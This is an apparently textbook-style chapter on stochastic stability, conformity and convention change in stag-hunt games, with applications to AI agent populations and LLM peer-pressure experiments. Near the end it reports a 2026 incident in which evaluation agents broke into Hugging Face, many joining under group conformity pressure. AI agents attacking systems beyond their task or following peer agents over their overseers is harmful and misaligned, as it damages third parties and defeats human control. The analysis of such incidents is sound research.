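*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which the more successful action spreads, but any agent may "mutate" to another action in any period. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models agents who see only part of the record of past play, choose the best reply to it and occasionally err. In both models, when errors are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all of the time.

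Suppose 20 agents play the running example, each judging by what the other 19 do. If all of them play Hare, an agent gains by switching to Stag only when at least 15 of the others play it, because the threshold lies between 14 out of 19 (74 per cent) and 15 out of 19 (79 per cent). So 15 agents must switch by mistake at the same time before anyone else has a reason to follow. If all 20 play Stag, an agent gains by switching to Hare once five of the others have, so five mistakes are enough.

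Both routes pass through the same state of 15 Stag players and five Hare players, where the population's next move depends on who reconsiders first. A Hare player sees 15 Stag players among the other 19 and changes to Stag, while a Stag player sees 14 and changes to Hare.

Suppose each agent errs independently in 1 per cent of rounds. The population leaves Stag when at least five of the 20 agents err in the same round, which happens about once in 730,000 rounds. It leaves Hare when at least 15 do, which happens about once in 7 × 10²⁵ rounds. The long-run share of time at Hare equals the chance of leaving Stag divided by the sum of the two chances, so the population spends all but about one part in 10²⁰ of its time at Hare. Rarer errors make the imbalance more extreme, because the chance of leaving Stag falls roughly as the fifth power of the error rate and the chance of leaving Hare as the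 fifteenth.

A state is stochastically stable if, as mistakes become vanishingly rare, the process spends almost all its time there in the long run. In the running example that state is all-Hare. In any symmetric game with two actions and two such equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, so it takes more errors to leave and is the stochastically stable one. The number of errors needed doesn't depend on which equilibrium has the higher payoff.

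Error counting can also favour the better convention. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) proved that the same kind of process selects efficient outcomes in pure coordination games, where players who fail to match get nothing. The running example becomes such a game if a Hare player gets 0 instead of 3 beside a Stag player. The belief threshold then falls to 3/7, and 20 agents need nine errors to leave Hare and 11 to leave Stag, so Stag becomes stochastically stable. Hare's long-run advantage in the original game therefore comes from its safety. Agents that weigh their partners' payoffs equally with their own also favour Stag in the long run, even with the original payoffs. Their threshold is 0.375, so they need eight errors to leave Hare and 12 to leave Stag.

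### When costly mistakes are rarer

In the count above, every mistake is equally likely. That seems wrong for agents who pay attention to payoffs, since a mistake in an all-Hare population costs 3 and a mistake in an all-Stag population costs only 1. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, study the most common alternative, the logit rule. If *S* and *H* are the expected payoffs of the two actions, an agent who reconsiders plays Stag with probability

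exp(β*S*) / (exp(β*S*) + exp(β*H*)).

The number β measures how closely the agent follows its payoffs. At β = 0 it chooses either action with equal probability, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the better action approaches 1. At β = 2, an agent errs 12 per cent of the time in an all-Stag population and 0.25 per cent of the time in an all-Hare population.

Under this rule, the difficulty of leaving a convention depends on the total payoff that the erring agents give up. The first agent to switch from all-Hare to Stag gives up 3. The second gives up slightly less because it can meet one other Stag player, and the first fifteen give up 22.9 in total. Five agents leaving all-Stag give up a total of 2.9. Measured by lost payoff, Hare is nearly eight times as hard to leave as Stag, compared with three times when measured by the number of errors.

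A single potential function gives the whole long-run pattern. It assigns a number to each pair of actions so that, when one agent changes its action, the number changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. We can set the potential to 0 for a Stag player paired with a Hare player. If the Hare player changes to Stag, its payoff rises from 3 to 4, so a Stag pair has a potential of 1. If the Stag player changes to Hare, its payoff rises from 0 to 3, so a Hare pair has a potential of 3.

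Twenty agents form 190 pairs. Since each agent's payoff is an average over 19 partners, the potential of the population is the sum over all pairs divided by 19. That makes 10 for all-Stag and 30 for all-Hare. In between it dips to 7.1, at 15 Stag players, which is the tipping state found earlier by counting. If agents reconsider one at a time by the logit rule, the long-run probability of each state is proportional to

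exp(β × potential),

a result that Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, sets out for a broad class of games. At β = 1, the population is in the all-Hare state e²⁰ times as often as in the all-Stag state, or about 485 million times.

The state with the highest potential may not have the highest total payoff, because the potential doesn't include the effect of an agent's change on others. When a Hare player switches to Stag against a Stag player, its own payoff rises by 1 and its partner's rises from 0 to 4, but the potential rises by only 1. Under the logit rule, the partner's gain doesn't make the agent more likely to switch. All-Stag gives the 20 agents a total of 80, compared with 60 at all-Hare, but has only a third of all-Hare's potential.

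### What such a history looks like

Young's 2015 survey lists five features to expect wherever people prefer to do what others do but occasionally do something else.

The first is persistence, meaning that a norm may outlast large changes in its costs and benefits. If the payoff from a joint hunt rose from 4 to 6, the 20 Hare players would still need ten simultaneous errors to leave Hare, so an observer might see no change for a very long time. One of Young's examples is hedge fund fees. For decades the standard was 2 per cent of assets a year plus 20 per cent of profits, and the 20 per cent goes back to Alfred Winslow Jones, who founded the first such fund in the 1940s.

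The second feature is tipping. When a norm gives way, it tends to do so suddenly, because each departure encourages the next. Persistence and tipping together produce the third feature, punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods under one convention alternate with rapid shifts to another.

The fourth feature, which Young calls compression, is that people behave more alike than their circumstances would suggest. Suppose a hare is worth 3.5 to one agent and 2.5 to another. In an all-Hare population both hunt hare, and in an all-Stag population both hunt stag, so they act alike despite valuing hares differently. Young reports a similar pattern in Illinois farm leases under which landowner and tenant split the harvest. Over 98 per cent of the leases used one of three divisions: half and half, two fifths and three fifths, or one third and two thirds. In one northern county nearly every farm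 used half and half, although the best land there was almost twice as productive as the worst.

In the south of the state, farms with similar soil often gave the tenant three fifths or two thirds. Young calls this fifth feature local conformity and global diversity. Communities that rarely interact can settle on different norms even when they are otherwise similar. The lease data do not fully prove this, since regions may differ in ways that nobody measured. But a hidden difference in wages or land would be unlikely to produce exactly one half in one region and two thirds in another.

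The standard example of a sudden shift is the end of foot binding in China. For centuries families bound their daughters' feet, a painful treatment lasting five to ten years, because families with sons preferred brides with bound feet. A family that stopped on its own risked leaving its daughter without a good husband. Emperors and officials tried to ban the custom and failed, yet it disappeared almost entirely within a generation.

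Young follows Gerry Mackie's 1996 account of how foot-binding ended. Reformers founded natural-foot societies, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each pledge therefore created possible husbands as well as unbound daughters. The case fits persistence and tipping well, but it gives little support to the idea that random mistakes end conventions, because families left the custom together and on purpose, after centuries in which isolated departures had evidently not been enough to end it.

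### Where the mistakes come from

The prediction of all-Hare depends on an assumption about how error rates compare between the two conventions. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) varies this assumption in a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 0.6. Agents err with probability ε while the population is in the basin of the safe equilibrium, and with the smaller probability ε^*a* in the basin of the better one. In a large population, the prediction changes to all-Stag once *a* exceeds 3/2.

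In the running example the corresponding figure is 3, because leaving Stag takes five errors, which now have a joint probability of roughly ε^(5*a*), and leaving Hare takes 15, with a joint probability of roughly ε¹⁵. If agents err one time in ten under Hare, they must err less than about once in 1,000 under Stag for the population to spend most of its time at Stag.

Bergin and Lipman also proved that small error rates, if they can vary from state to state, can be chosen to bring the process as close as one likes to any long-run outcome that is possible without errors. This includes any division of time between the two conventions. Rare mistakes therefore yield a unique prediction only if something restricts how their rates vary. To change which convention is stochastically stable, the rates have to shrink towards zero at different speeds. A fixed ratio between them, such as half as many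 errors under Stag, does not change it.

There are reasons to expect mistake rates to differ greatly between the two conventions, but they disagree on which convention has the higher rate. If mistakes are experiments, agents in an all-Stag population have little reason to make them, because they already earn the most the game offers. Agents in an all-Hare population might experiment in the hope of something better. Bergin and Lipman describe this case as plausible, and it favours Stag. If mistakes are failures of attention, agents should make more of them when mistakes reduce their payoff less, as they do in an all-Stag population. The logit rule builds in this second assumption.

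In the laboratory stag hunts of Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, people responded more strongly to larger payoff differences, which offers some support for the logit rule. The support is indirect because the experiments tracked how groups moved towards an equilibrium over a limited number of rounds, while the theory depends on how often players depart from an equilibrium that the group has already reached.

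Deliberate experiments could have a much larger effect than a change in mistake rates. Hwang and Rey-Bellet consider agents who deviate from a convention only to try one they would prefer if everyone adopted it. In the bargaining games they study, this leads to more equal divisions. In the stag hunt, the same assumption means that agents sometimes try Stag in a Hare population but never try Hare in a Stag population. Once such a population reached Stag, it would never leave, so Stag would be the long-run outcome at any belief threshold below one. Reaching Stag would still require 15 of 20 agents to experiment at the same time.

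### How long the wait is

A long-run prediction is useful only if the population reaches the predicted outcome soon enough to matter. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, applied this test to the models with rare errors. One of his games has two conventions, worth 2 and 1, and the better one is also risk-dominant. He started 200 agents at the worse convention and let each err in 10 per cent of rounds. The population moves to the better convention only after more than a third of the agents err at the same time, which takes an expected 6.57 × 10¹⁸ rounds, or about 200 billion years at one round a second.

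The running example gives similar figures. The table uses the same error rate of 10 per cent and assumes that agents err independently.

| Agents | Errors needed to leave Stag | Expected rounds | Errors needed to leave Hare | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 23 | 15 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 25 | 77,000 | 75 | 5.5 × 10⁵² |
| 200 | 50 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 150 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁴ |

The wait grows exponentially with the population because a fixed fraction of the agents must err to cause a switch, and that fraction is well above the error rate. Twenty Stag players lose their convention almost at once, while two hundred could keep it for a billion rounds, although Hare is the stochastically stable state in both cases. Sandholm concludes that, unless the population is small and fixed in size, we should expect the convention that learning without errors would reach from the starting point. He and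 Ady Pauzner also found that a population that keeps growing, even extremely slowly, is virtually certain never to leave its first convention if errors are rare enough.

Sandholm found the same difficulty in a model without errors, where agents exchange messages before they act. The messages have no meaning at first, and agents drift at random between strategies with equal payoffs. Suppose everyone plays Hare and, by chance, sends the same message. An agent can then switch to the unused message and play Stag only with others who send it. This leaves its payoff unchanged while nobody else does the same, and raises it as soon as somebody does. The model therefore predicts the better convention, and a population that reaches it can never drift away. But the wait again grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sandholm surveyed three kinds of model and found the predictions credible only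 for the kind in which agents interact mainly with neighbours.

Larger amounts of noise change the picture. Kreindler and Young (2013), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection*, agree that the wait can be extremely long when noise is extremely small, but show that a population can converge quickly even when everyone meets everyone. The running example shows how this can happen under the logit rule. When a share *x* of a large population plays Stag, an agent that reconsiders chooses Stag with probability

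1 / (1 + exp(−β(4*x* − 3))).

If this probability is lower than *x*, the share of agents playing Stag falls on average, even if errors don't happen to cluster. When β is below about 3.6, the probability is lower than *x* at every share from 100 per cent down to the point where few agents still play Stag. At β = 3.6, an agent surrounded by Stag players errs just under 3 per cent of the time. Each error narrows the payoff difference and makes the next error more likely, so agents gradually abandon Stag. At β = 3, half of a large population has left Stag after each agent has reconsidered about five times, whether there are a thousand agents or a million.

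If agents instead erred at a fixed rate of 3 per cent, 97 per cent of them would go on playing Stag and the convention would hold. Fast convergence depends on agents erring more often when an error loses them less payoff. In this game, it also happens only from Stag to Hare, because no value of β makes a large population drift the other way.

Agents who see only a few others can also abandon a convention quickly. Arieli and Young's *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* cites a 2015 result by Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux that sufficiently small samples speed up convergence in a class of games. Suppose each agent looks at two others and plays Stag only if both did. If 95 per cent play Stag in one round, about 90 per cent do in the next, then 81, 66, 44 and 19 per cent. Larger samples can prevent this. If each agent instead looks at five others and plays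 Stag if at least four of them did, a population that starts at 95 per cent moves closer to all-Stag.

An experiment by Edoardo Gallo, which Young describes, supports the idea that people with little information are easier to move away from a convention. Groups of six buyers bargained for 50 rounds with a computerised seller over 17 units. The seller made its best reply 95 per cent of the time and a random demand otherwise. As the theory predicts, buyers who saw eight of the seller's past demands each round asked for about 10 per cent more than buyers in groups where most members saw only two. The experiment tests one step in the argument, the effect of sample size, but 50 rounds are too few to test which norm prevails in the long run.

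### Faster agents and shared errors

None of these models is specifically about AI agents, so applying them to such agents requires inference. The simplest difference is that AI agents can play rounds much faster. A population of 200 Stag players that err independently in 10 per cent of rounds takes 1.1 billion rounds to collapse. That is about three million years at one round a day, but about 13 days at a thousand rounds a second, which can be within the life of a software deployment.

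However, faster interaction only divides the wait by a constant, whereas each added agent multiplies it. Doubling the population to 400 lengthens the 13-day wait to about five million years. Roughly 75 extra agents cancel a thousandfold increase in speed for a population leaving Stag, and about six do so for one leaving Hare. Faster interaction thus shortens the life of a good convention in a moderately sized group far more than it helps a large group escape a bad one. If the number of agents also keeps growing, as it may well do, Sandholm and Pauzner's result suggests that the first convention matters even more.

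Designers can also set the error rate directly. Many reinforcement learners explore often at first and less as training goes on. Suppose each of the 20 agents errs with probability 1/*t* in round *t*. The chance that five err together then shrinks so fast that the expected number of such rounds over all time is finite. The population changes convention a few times at most and may settle on either one. Stochastic stability can't be used to predict which one, because it requires the error rate to stay the same long enough for many shifts to occur.

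The largest difference may be that AI agents are often copies of one model. The counts above multiply small probabilities together, which is valid only if agents err independently. Copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so given the same input and no randomness in choosing the output, they should make the same mistakes. In practice their inputs, histories and random draws differ, so their errors will coincide only in part, and the amount of overlap has to be measured.

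A calculation shows why the amount matters. The 20 agents are divided into blocks of copies, and the agents in each block all err together in 1 per cent of rounds. It still takes five Hare players to move the population from Stag to Hare, and 15 Stag players to move it back.

| Agents that err together | Expected rounds to leave Stag | Expected rounds to leave Hare | Long-run share of time at Stag |
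|---|---|---|---|
| None (all independent) | 730,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Four blocks of five | 25 | 250,000 | 0.01% |
| Two blocks of ten | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| One block of 20 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

With four blocks, one shared error is enough to end Stag, but three blocks must err together to end Hare. Hare is still the favoured convention, but the expected wait for it to end, previously too long to matter in practice, falls to 250,000 rounds. When all 20 agents err together, a single error overturns either convention, so having the larger basin is no longer an advantage.

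Even rare shared errors can have this effect. If each of the 20 agents errs independently in 1 per cent of rounds, as before, and a disturbance also makes all of them switch at once, on average once in 100,000 rounds, the population spends about 53 per cent of its time at Hare instead of nearly all of it. This happens because the disturbance is much more common than five independent errors in the same round. The pledges against foot binding worked similarly, by making many families abandon the custom together.

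This calculation assumes that a shared error is as likely to move the agents from Hare to Stag as from Stag to Hare, but real shared errors may well be more likely in one direction. An update that made every copy slightly more cautious could end a Stag convention in one step, and no corresponding event would restore it. Error rates would then differ between the two conventions, as in Bergin and Lipman's model, and the long-run outcome would depend mainly on which mistakes the shared model tends to make.

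## How conformity changes thresholds and persistence

Conformity is a tendency to do what most others do, beyond what the game's own payoffs justify. Researchers use the word for several mechanisms, which can lead to different choices in the same situation. Suppose an agent in the running example sees 60 of 100 others playing Stag. If it copies the majority, it plays Stag. If it treats the 60 only as evidence about its next partner, it plays Hare, because 0.6 is below the belief threshold of 0.75. If it values matching its partner for its own sake, its choice depends on how much it values matching.

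Cartwright (2007), in *On the Emergence of Social Norms*, models people who conform to fit in or to avoid guilt. He distinguishes them from "informational" conformists, who imitate popular actions in the hope of choosing better.

### A payoff for matching

Suppose each player in the running example gets a bonus *k* whenever both choose the same action, whichever action it is. Two Stag players now get 4 + *k* each and two Hare players get 3 + *k* each, while a mismatched pair still gets 0 and 3. Joining a Stag player gains 1 + *k*, and hunting stag alone loses 3 + *k*, so the threshold becomes

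*p*\* = (3 + *k*) / (4 + 2*k*).

A bonus of 2 for matching lowers the threshold share of Stag players from 0.75 to 0.625. A population that starts with 70 per cent Stag players now moves to Stag, whereas without the bonus it would move to Hare. Larger bonuses bring the threshold closer to one half, but it always stays above one half, so Hare remains risk-dominant.

The bonus's effect on how long each convention lasts depends on the kind of mistakes agents make. If every mistake is equally likely, the bonus matters only because it moves the threshold. With *k* = 2, a group of 20 needs eight simultaneous errors to leave Stag, up from five without the bonus, and 12 to leave Hare, down from 15. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected wait to leave Stag rises from 730,000 rounds to about 9 × 10¹⁰, and the wait to leave Hare falls from 7 × 10²⁵ to about 9 × 10¹⁸, which is still far longer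 than the wait to leave Stag.

Under the logit rule, where costlier mistakes are rarer, the bonus has a further effect because it makes every departure from a convention more expensive. When a share *x* of a large population plays Stag, Stag's advantage over Hare is

(4 + 2*k*)*x* − (3 + *k*).

This is 1 + *k* when everyone plays Stag, and it falls in a straight line to zero at the threshold. To get there, a share (1 + *k*)/(4 + 2*k*) of the *n* agents must switch to Hare by mistake, and on average each gives up half of 1 + *k*. The total payoff they give up, which is the barrier to leaving Stag, is therefore

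*n*(1 + *k*)² / (2(4 + 2*k*)).

The same steps from the other end give the barrier to leaving Hare:

*n*(3 + *k*)² / (2(4 + 2*k*)).

| Bonus *k* | Threshold *p*\* | Barrier to leaving Stag | Barrier to leaving Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.125*n* | 1.125*n* |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333*n* | 1.333*n* |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.563*n* | 1.563*n* |
| 4 | 0.583 | 1.042*n* | 2.042*n* |

Both barriers grow with the bonus, but their difference is always *n*, because (3 + *k*)² − (1 + *k*)² equals 2(4 + 2*k*). When agents follow their payoffs closely, the expected wait grows roughly as the exponential of β times the barrier, so the bonus multiplies both waits by about the same factor. The long periods of a punctuated equilibrium get longer, but the share of time at each convention stays the same. This result is exact under the potential function, because the bonus adds *k* to the potential of every matched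 pair, whether the pair plays Stag or Hare. With or without the bonus, 20 agents at β = 1 are about 485 million times as likely to be at all-Hare as at all-Stag.

With a bonus for matching, a large population can also keep a Stag convention through much more noise. Without the bonus, it drifts from Stag to Hare whenever β is below about 3.6, but with *k* = 2 it does so only when β is below about 0.96. At β = 1, an agent surrounded by Stag players errs 27 per cent of the time without the bonus and 5 per cent of the time with it. A designer whose agents already play Stag can therefore use a reward for matching to protect the convention, but the same reward makes Hare harder to escape if the agents play Hare and follow the logit rule.

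The calculation assumes that everyone gives up the same amount by conforming, but in Cartwright's model this amount varies. Each person has an ideal action on a scale, loses by moving away from it, and gains by following the norm, and gains more when many others follow it. People whose ideal is already close to the norm join first, which makes joining worthwhile for people whose ideals are further away. Under his conditions, if a share ρ of the population conforms in one period, everyone whose ideal is within a scaled distance ρ of the norm conforms in the next. Conformity therefore spreads if more than a share ρ of people have ideals within that distance. Whether it spreads does not depend on whether people would be better off with the norm or without it.

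### When a better norm appears

A preference for matching others can also delay a change that would otherwise happen by itself. *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) models this with a number *c*, from 0 to 1, that represents a society's need for coordination. An agent following a norm worth *v* gets *v* if its partner follows the same norm and (1 − *c*)*v* if not. A mismatch is therefore worth as much as a match when *c* = 0 and nothing when *c* = 1.

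Suppose an old norm is worth 3 and a new one is worth 4. If *c* is 0.2, the first agent to adopt the new norm gets 3.2, more than the old norm's 3, so the new norm can spread from a few adopters. If *c* is 0.3, the first adopter gets only 2.8 and has reason to return to the old norm. The change happens at *c* = (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. Above that value, the new norm spreads only after enough of the population has adopted it, about 10 per cent at *c* = 0.3, 29 per cent at *c* = 0.5 and 43 per cent at *c* = 1.

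Even below the dividing value, a stronger need for coordination slows the early spread of the new norm. Under replicator dynamics, when 5 per cent of agents follow the new norm, a population with *c* = 0.2 switches less than half as fast as one with *c* = 0.1. Once more than four in seven agents have switched, the population with the stronger need switches faster, but by then it is usually too far behind to catch up.

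De and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of 2,500 agents on a grid, each interacting with four neighbours. After 2,500 of the 6,000 rounds in each run, they swapped the values of the two norms, so that the established norm became the worse one. Populations with a higher *c* took longer to change, and with a high enough *c* they might not change at all. In another set of runs, agents could copy each other's willingness to experiment as well as their norms. Low rates of experimentation became dominant where the need for coordination was strong. A population that punishes mismatches therefore produces fewer of the departures that could dislodge its norm, which makes the norm more persistent. The simulations support the argument's logic, but they are not evidence about how fast any real society changes.

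In this model, a stronger need to match raises the share that the better norm must reach from zero towards 43 per cent. In the stag hunt, the matching bonus lowers that share from 75 per cent towards 50. These results are compatible because a strong enough desire to match outweighs the other differences between two actions, so the outcome depends mainly on which has more followers. This helps a good action that is risky to take alone, and hurts one that agents would have adopted without pressure to match.

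### Copying the majority

Agents can also conform without getting any payoff from it. In their work on cultural evolution, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson treated conformity as a learning rule, a disproportionate tendency to copy whatever is common. If 60 per cent of a population does something, a learner who copies one person at random has a 60 per cent chance of picking it up, so its share stays the same on average. A conformist learner has a higher chance of picking it up, so the behaviour spreads further.

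Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, combine this rule with the imitation of success. Each agent looks at one other agent at a time. With probability 1 − α it considers copying that agent if the other earned more, and with probability α it considers copying if the other's action is the more common one. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the share ρ of cooperators changes at the rate

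ρ(1 − ρ)[γ(π_C − π_D) + α(2ρ − 1)].

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and γ is (1 − α)/θ, where θ is a scale set by the spread of the payoffs. Without conformity, α is 0 and the equation is ordinary replicator dynamics. The conformist term is positive when cooperators are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority.

In the running example, π_C − π_D is 4ρ − 3, and the bracket equals zero at ρ = (3 + *k*)/(4 + 2*k*), where *k* = α/γ. Majority copying therefore shifts the threshold exactly as a matching bonus would. With θ set to 4, the largest gap between payoffs in the table, a population that imitates by conformity a third of the time behaves like one with a bonus of 2. The copiers do not receive this bonus, however, so agents in a population they have led to Hare still earn 3 each.

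Conformity can also make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs alone never do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and almost everyone cooperating, a defector earns 5 and a cooperator 3. If θ = 5, imitating successful agents therefore spreads defection with a strength of (1 − α) × 2/5. Conformity favours cooperation, the majority's choice, with a strength of α, so it outweighs this effect when α exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Even then, cooperation wins only if enough agents cooperate at the start. At α = 0.4 their share must exceed 76 per cent, and cooperators who start in the minority cannot win at any value of α.

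Cooperation that a population maintains by copying is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because each agent would earn more by defecting. It lasts only while enough agents keep copying, and a single agent that considers only payoffs can exploit all the others.

Peña and colleagues then had 10,000 agents play with and learn from only their neighbours on a network. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned between 1 and 2 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. On rings, where every agent has the same number of neighbours, conformity increased cooperation by helping cooperators form clusters.

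Conformity often hindered cooperation on scale-free networks, which have many agents with few links and a few hubs with a great many. A hub plays more games than its neighbours and so collects a higher total payoff, and agents that imitate success copy it. As its neighbours adopt its strategy, a defecting hub's payoff falls and a cooperating hub's payoff rises, so hubs tend to end up cooperating and to keep others doing so. But a conformist hub will copy a neighbour with a low payoff if most of its neighbours use the same strategy. Defection usually spreads in the first rounds, and conformist hubs adopt it.

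In runs with an average of eight links per agent and a reward of 1.35 for exploiting a cooperator, cooperation settled at around 90 per cent without conformity. With conformity, each run went quickly to full cooperation or full defection. On such networks, changing the initial share of cooperators from 45 to 55 per cent could reverse the outcome, so conformity made the population more path dependent as well as less cooperative on average. The hubs' influence depends on agents comparing total payoffs across all their links, and it weakens if they compare average payoffs instead. Peña and colleagues did not simulate a stag hunt, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to assurance games.

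### Following others as inference

Many agents that follow a crowd are only using it as evidence. An agent that sees 80 of 100 others playing Stag and joins them is choosing the best response to that evidence, and it would do the same even if it had no preference for matching others.

Following others can also be sensible when a question has a right answer, but this depends heavily on how independent the agent should think its peers are. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of its answer to a question with two options, and each of seven peers is right 70 per cent of the time. If all seven give the other answer and they err independently, the odds are about 42 to 1 that they are right, so the agent should change its mind. If the peers are copies of one model that always make the same mistake, their seven answers provide no more evidence than one answer, and the odds are nearly 4 to 1 that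 the agent is right.

Conformist psychology and incentives to coordinate look much alike from the outside. In *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe name either one, or a mix of the two, as a common explanation for why populations keep one custom and then shift abruptly to another. Which mechanism is at work matters to anyone who wants to change the custom. Better information about what others are about to do can change what agents do if they reason from evidence, but agents that copy the majority will wait until the majority has moved.

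### Conformity tests on language models

Most experiments on conformity in language models adapt Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which people heard several others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered alone and then again after seeing scripted answers from six other agents. The conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing the other agents' answers.

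When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five families had an average conformity rate of 23.5 per cent, ranging from 10 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 40 per cent for Gemma 2. Size made a large difference within a family. A small version of Qwen2 gave up 95 per cent of its correct answers, while a version ten times larger gave up 29 per cent.

In another condition, the peers answered several earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, and the average conformity rate rose to 31.3 per cent. For one Llama 3 model, it rose from 34 per cent after one earlier question to 44 per cent after five. A sensible reasoner would also trust peers more after a longer record of correct answers, so this increase is not evidence against the models making inferences from their peers' answers.

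The highest average, 47.2 per cent, comes from a condition in which the peers answered the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. Models that got the last question wrong were therefore disagreeing with a unanimous, correct majority. This is better described as distrust, although Weng and colleagues count it as conformity. They also acknowledge that their design is a "necessary, yet not sufficient" test of conformity.

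In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) measured how much peer disagreement it takes to change a model's answer. They asked yes-or-no questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI, told the model what it had supposedly answered before, and told it what share of ten peers had answered the opposite. As that share rose, the model's chance of switching stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash generally needed more than 70 per cent of its peers to disagree before it switched half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they tested on a smaller set of questions, needed only about 40 to 50 per cent.

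The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On questions about attitudes, Gemini switched from yes to no at 63 per cent disagreement, but from no to yes only at 93 per cent. On questions about values, it switched more easily from no to yes. A single threshold per model is therefore a rough summary. Thresholds this high could still keep a population divided. If every agent needs 70 per cent disagreement to switch, a group split 60 to 40 can stay split, because even the minority faces only about 60 per cent disagreement.

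This design cannot distinguish conformity from inference. The questions have no scored right answer, and the prompt tells the model to take its peers' responses into account, so a model that switches may be following instructions.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. When the peers had no labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3 per cent of the time. In other trials, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers blue or green, without explaining what the colours meant. The models then switched 16.4 per cent of the time when the peers were in their own group and 4.2 per cent when the peers were in the other group.

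The colours give no information about who is likely to be right, so ordinary inference about accuracy does not explain the gap. A model might still assume that two named groups are rivals and expect the other side to mislead it. The test isolates the effect of the label but does not show how much of the original 13.3 per cent comes from inference. The drop for the other group has much stronger statistical support than the rise for the model's own group.

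A single ally who gives the right answer reduces conformity in people, from about 32 to 5.5 per cent in Asch's work. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments with AI models, averaged over several kinds of group label, an ally made almost no difference when it came from the same group as the model and the wrong majority, and raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent when it came from the other group. Requiring the models to reason step by step before answering reduced conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the effects of group labels.

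Other evidence is mixed on whether models' conformity reflects competent inference. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews a study by Zhu and colleagues in which models conformed more when they were less certain, as good reasoners should. It also cites Qu and colleagues' finding that wrong peers had a stronger effect in turning models away from correct answers than right peers had in correcting their mistakes. This finding is harder to reconcile with competent inference, since a model that checks its peers' answers ought to find the right ones more convincing.

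*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that language models' choices fit fictitious play well in a game where pairs of agents earn points by naming the same letter. In fictitious play, an agent makes the best reply to how often its partners have chosen each option. The fit suggests that the models act on beliefs about their partners, but a rule of copying the majority would fit equally well, because the best reply in a game that rewards only matching is the partners' most common past choice.

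A stag hunt would distinguish agents that copy the majority from agents that reason from the payoffs. In the running example, a majority copier plays Stag whenever more than half of the others do, while an agent that reasons from the payoffs does so only once three quarters do. An experimenter could show a model populations in which between 50 and 75 per cent play Stag and see whether it plays Stag too, then change the payoffs and see whether its switching point moves. The results would not distinguish majority copying from a preference for matching others, because both shift the threshold in the same way.

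The conformity rates in all these tests are specific to the models and prompts used, and several of the models were old by 2026. Larger models and models that reason before answering conformed less, so the rates may overstate how readily the most capable current systems conform.

### Participation in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Soffer and colleagues, investigators also described a shared group identity among the agents and strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms. This is consistent with a cascade, in which each agent that joins makes the next more likely to join. But the incident was not an experiment, and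 agents with similar training and the same task could have joined for the same reasons without influencing one another. Those that did respond to the others may have concluded from their messages that joining would help with the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare these agents with similar ones that could not see what the others were doing.

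## How networks and memory shape which convention spreads

In models where any agent may meet any other, rare mistakes take a long time to change the convention because a large share of the population has to err at once. Many agents, however, deal with only a few others. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares the two cases. It finds that history largely determines what agents do when everyone in a large population meets everyone else, but the risk-dominant convention may well take over within a realistic time if agents interact with small sets of neighbours.

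### Neighbours on a ring

Suppose the agents in the running example stand in a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. A Stag player with one Stag and one Hare neighbour averages 2 but would get 3 by playing Hare, so it switches. The next Stag player in the cluster then has a Hare neighbour too, and switches for the same reason. A Stag cluster of any length therefore shrinks inward from its edges.

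A single mistake can spread Hare through a ring where every agent plays Stag. An agent that slips to Hare would do better to return to Stag, but each of its two neighbours now has a Hare player beside it and would do better to switch to Hare. If the three reconsider in random order, one of the neighbours goes first two times in three and switches. The two adjacent Hare players then have no reason to change back, and Hare spreads from them around the ring.

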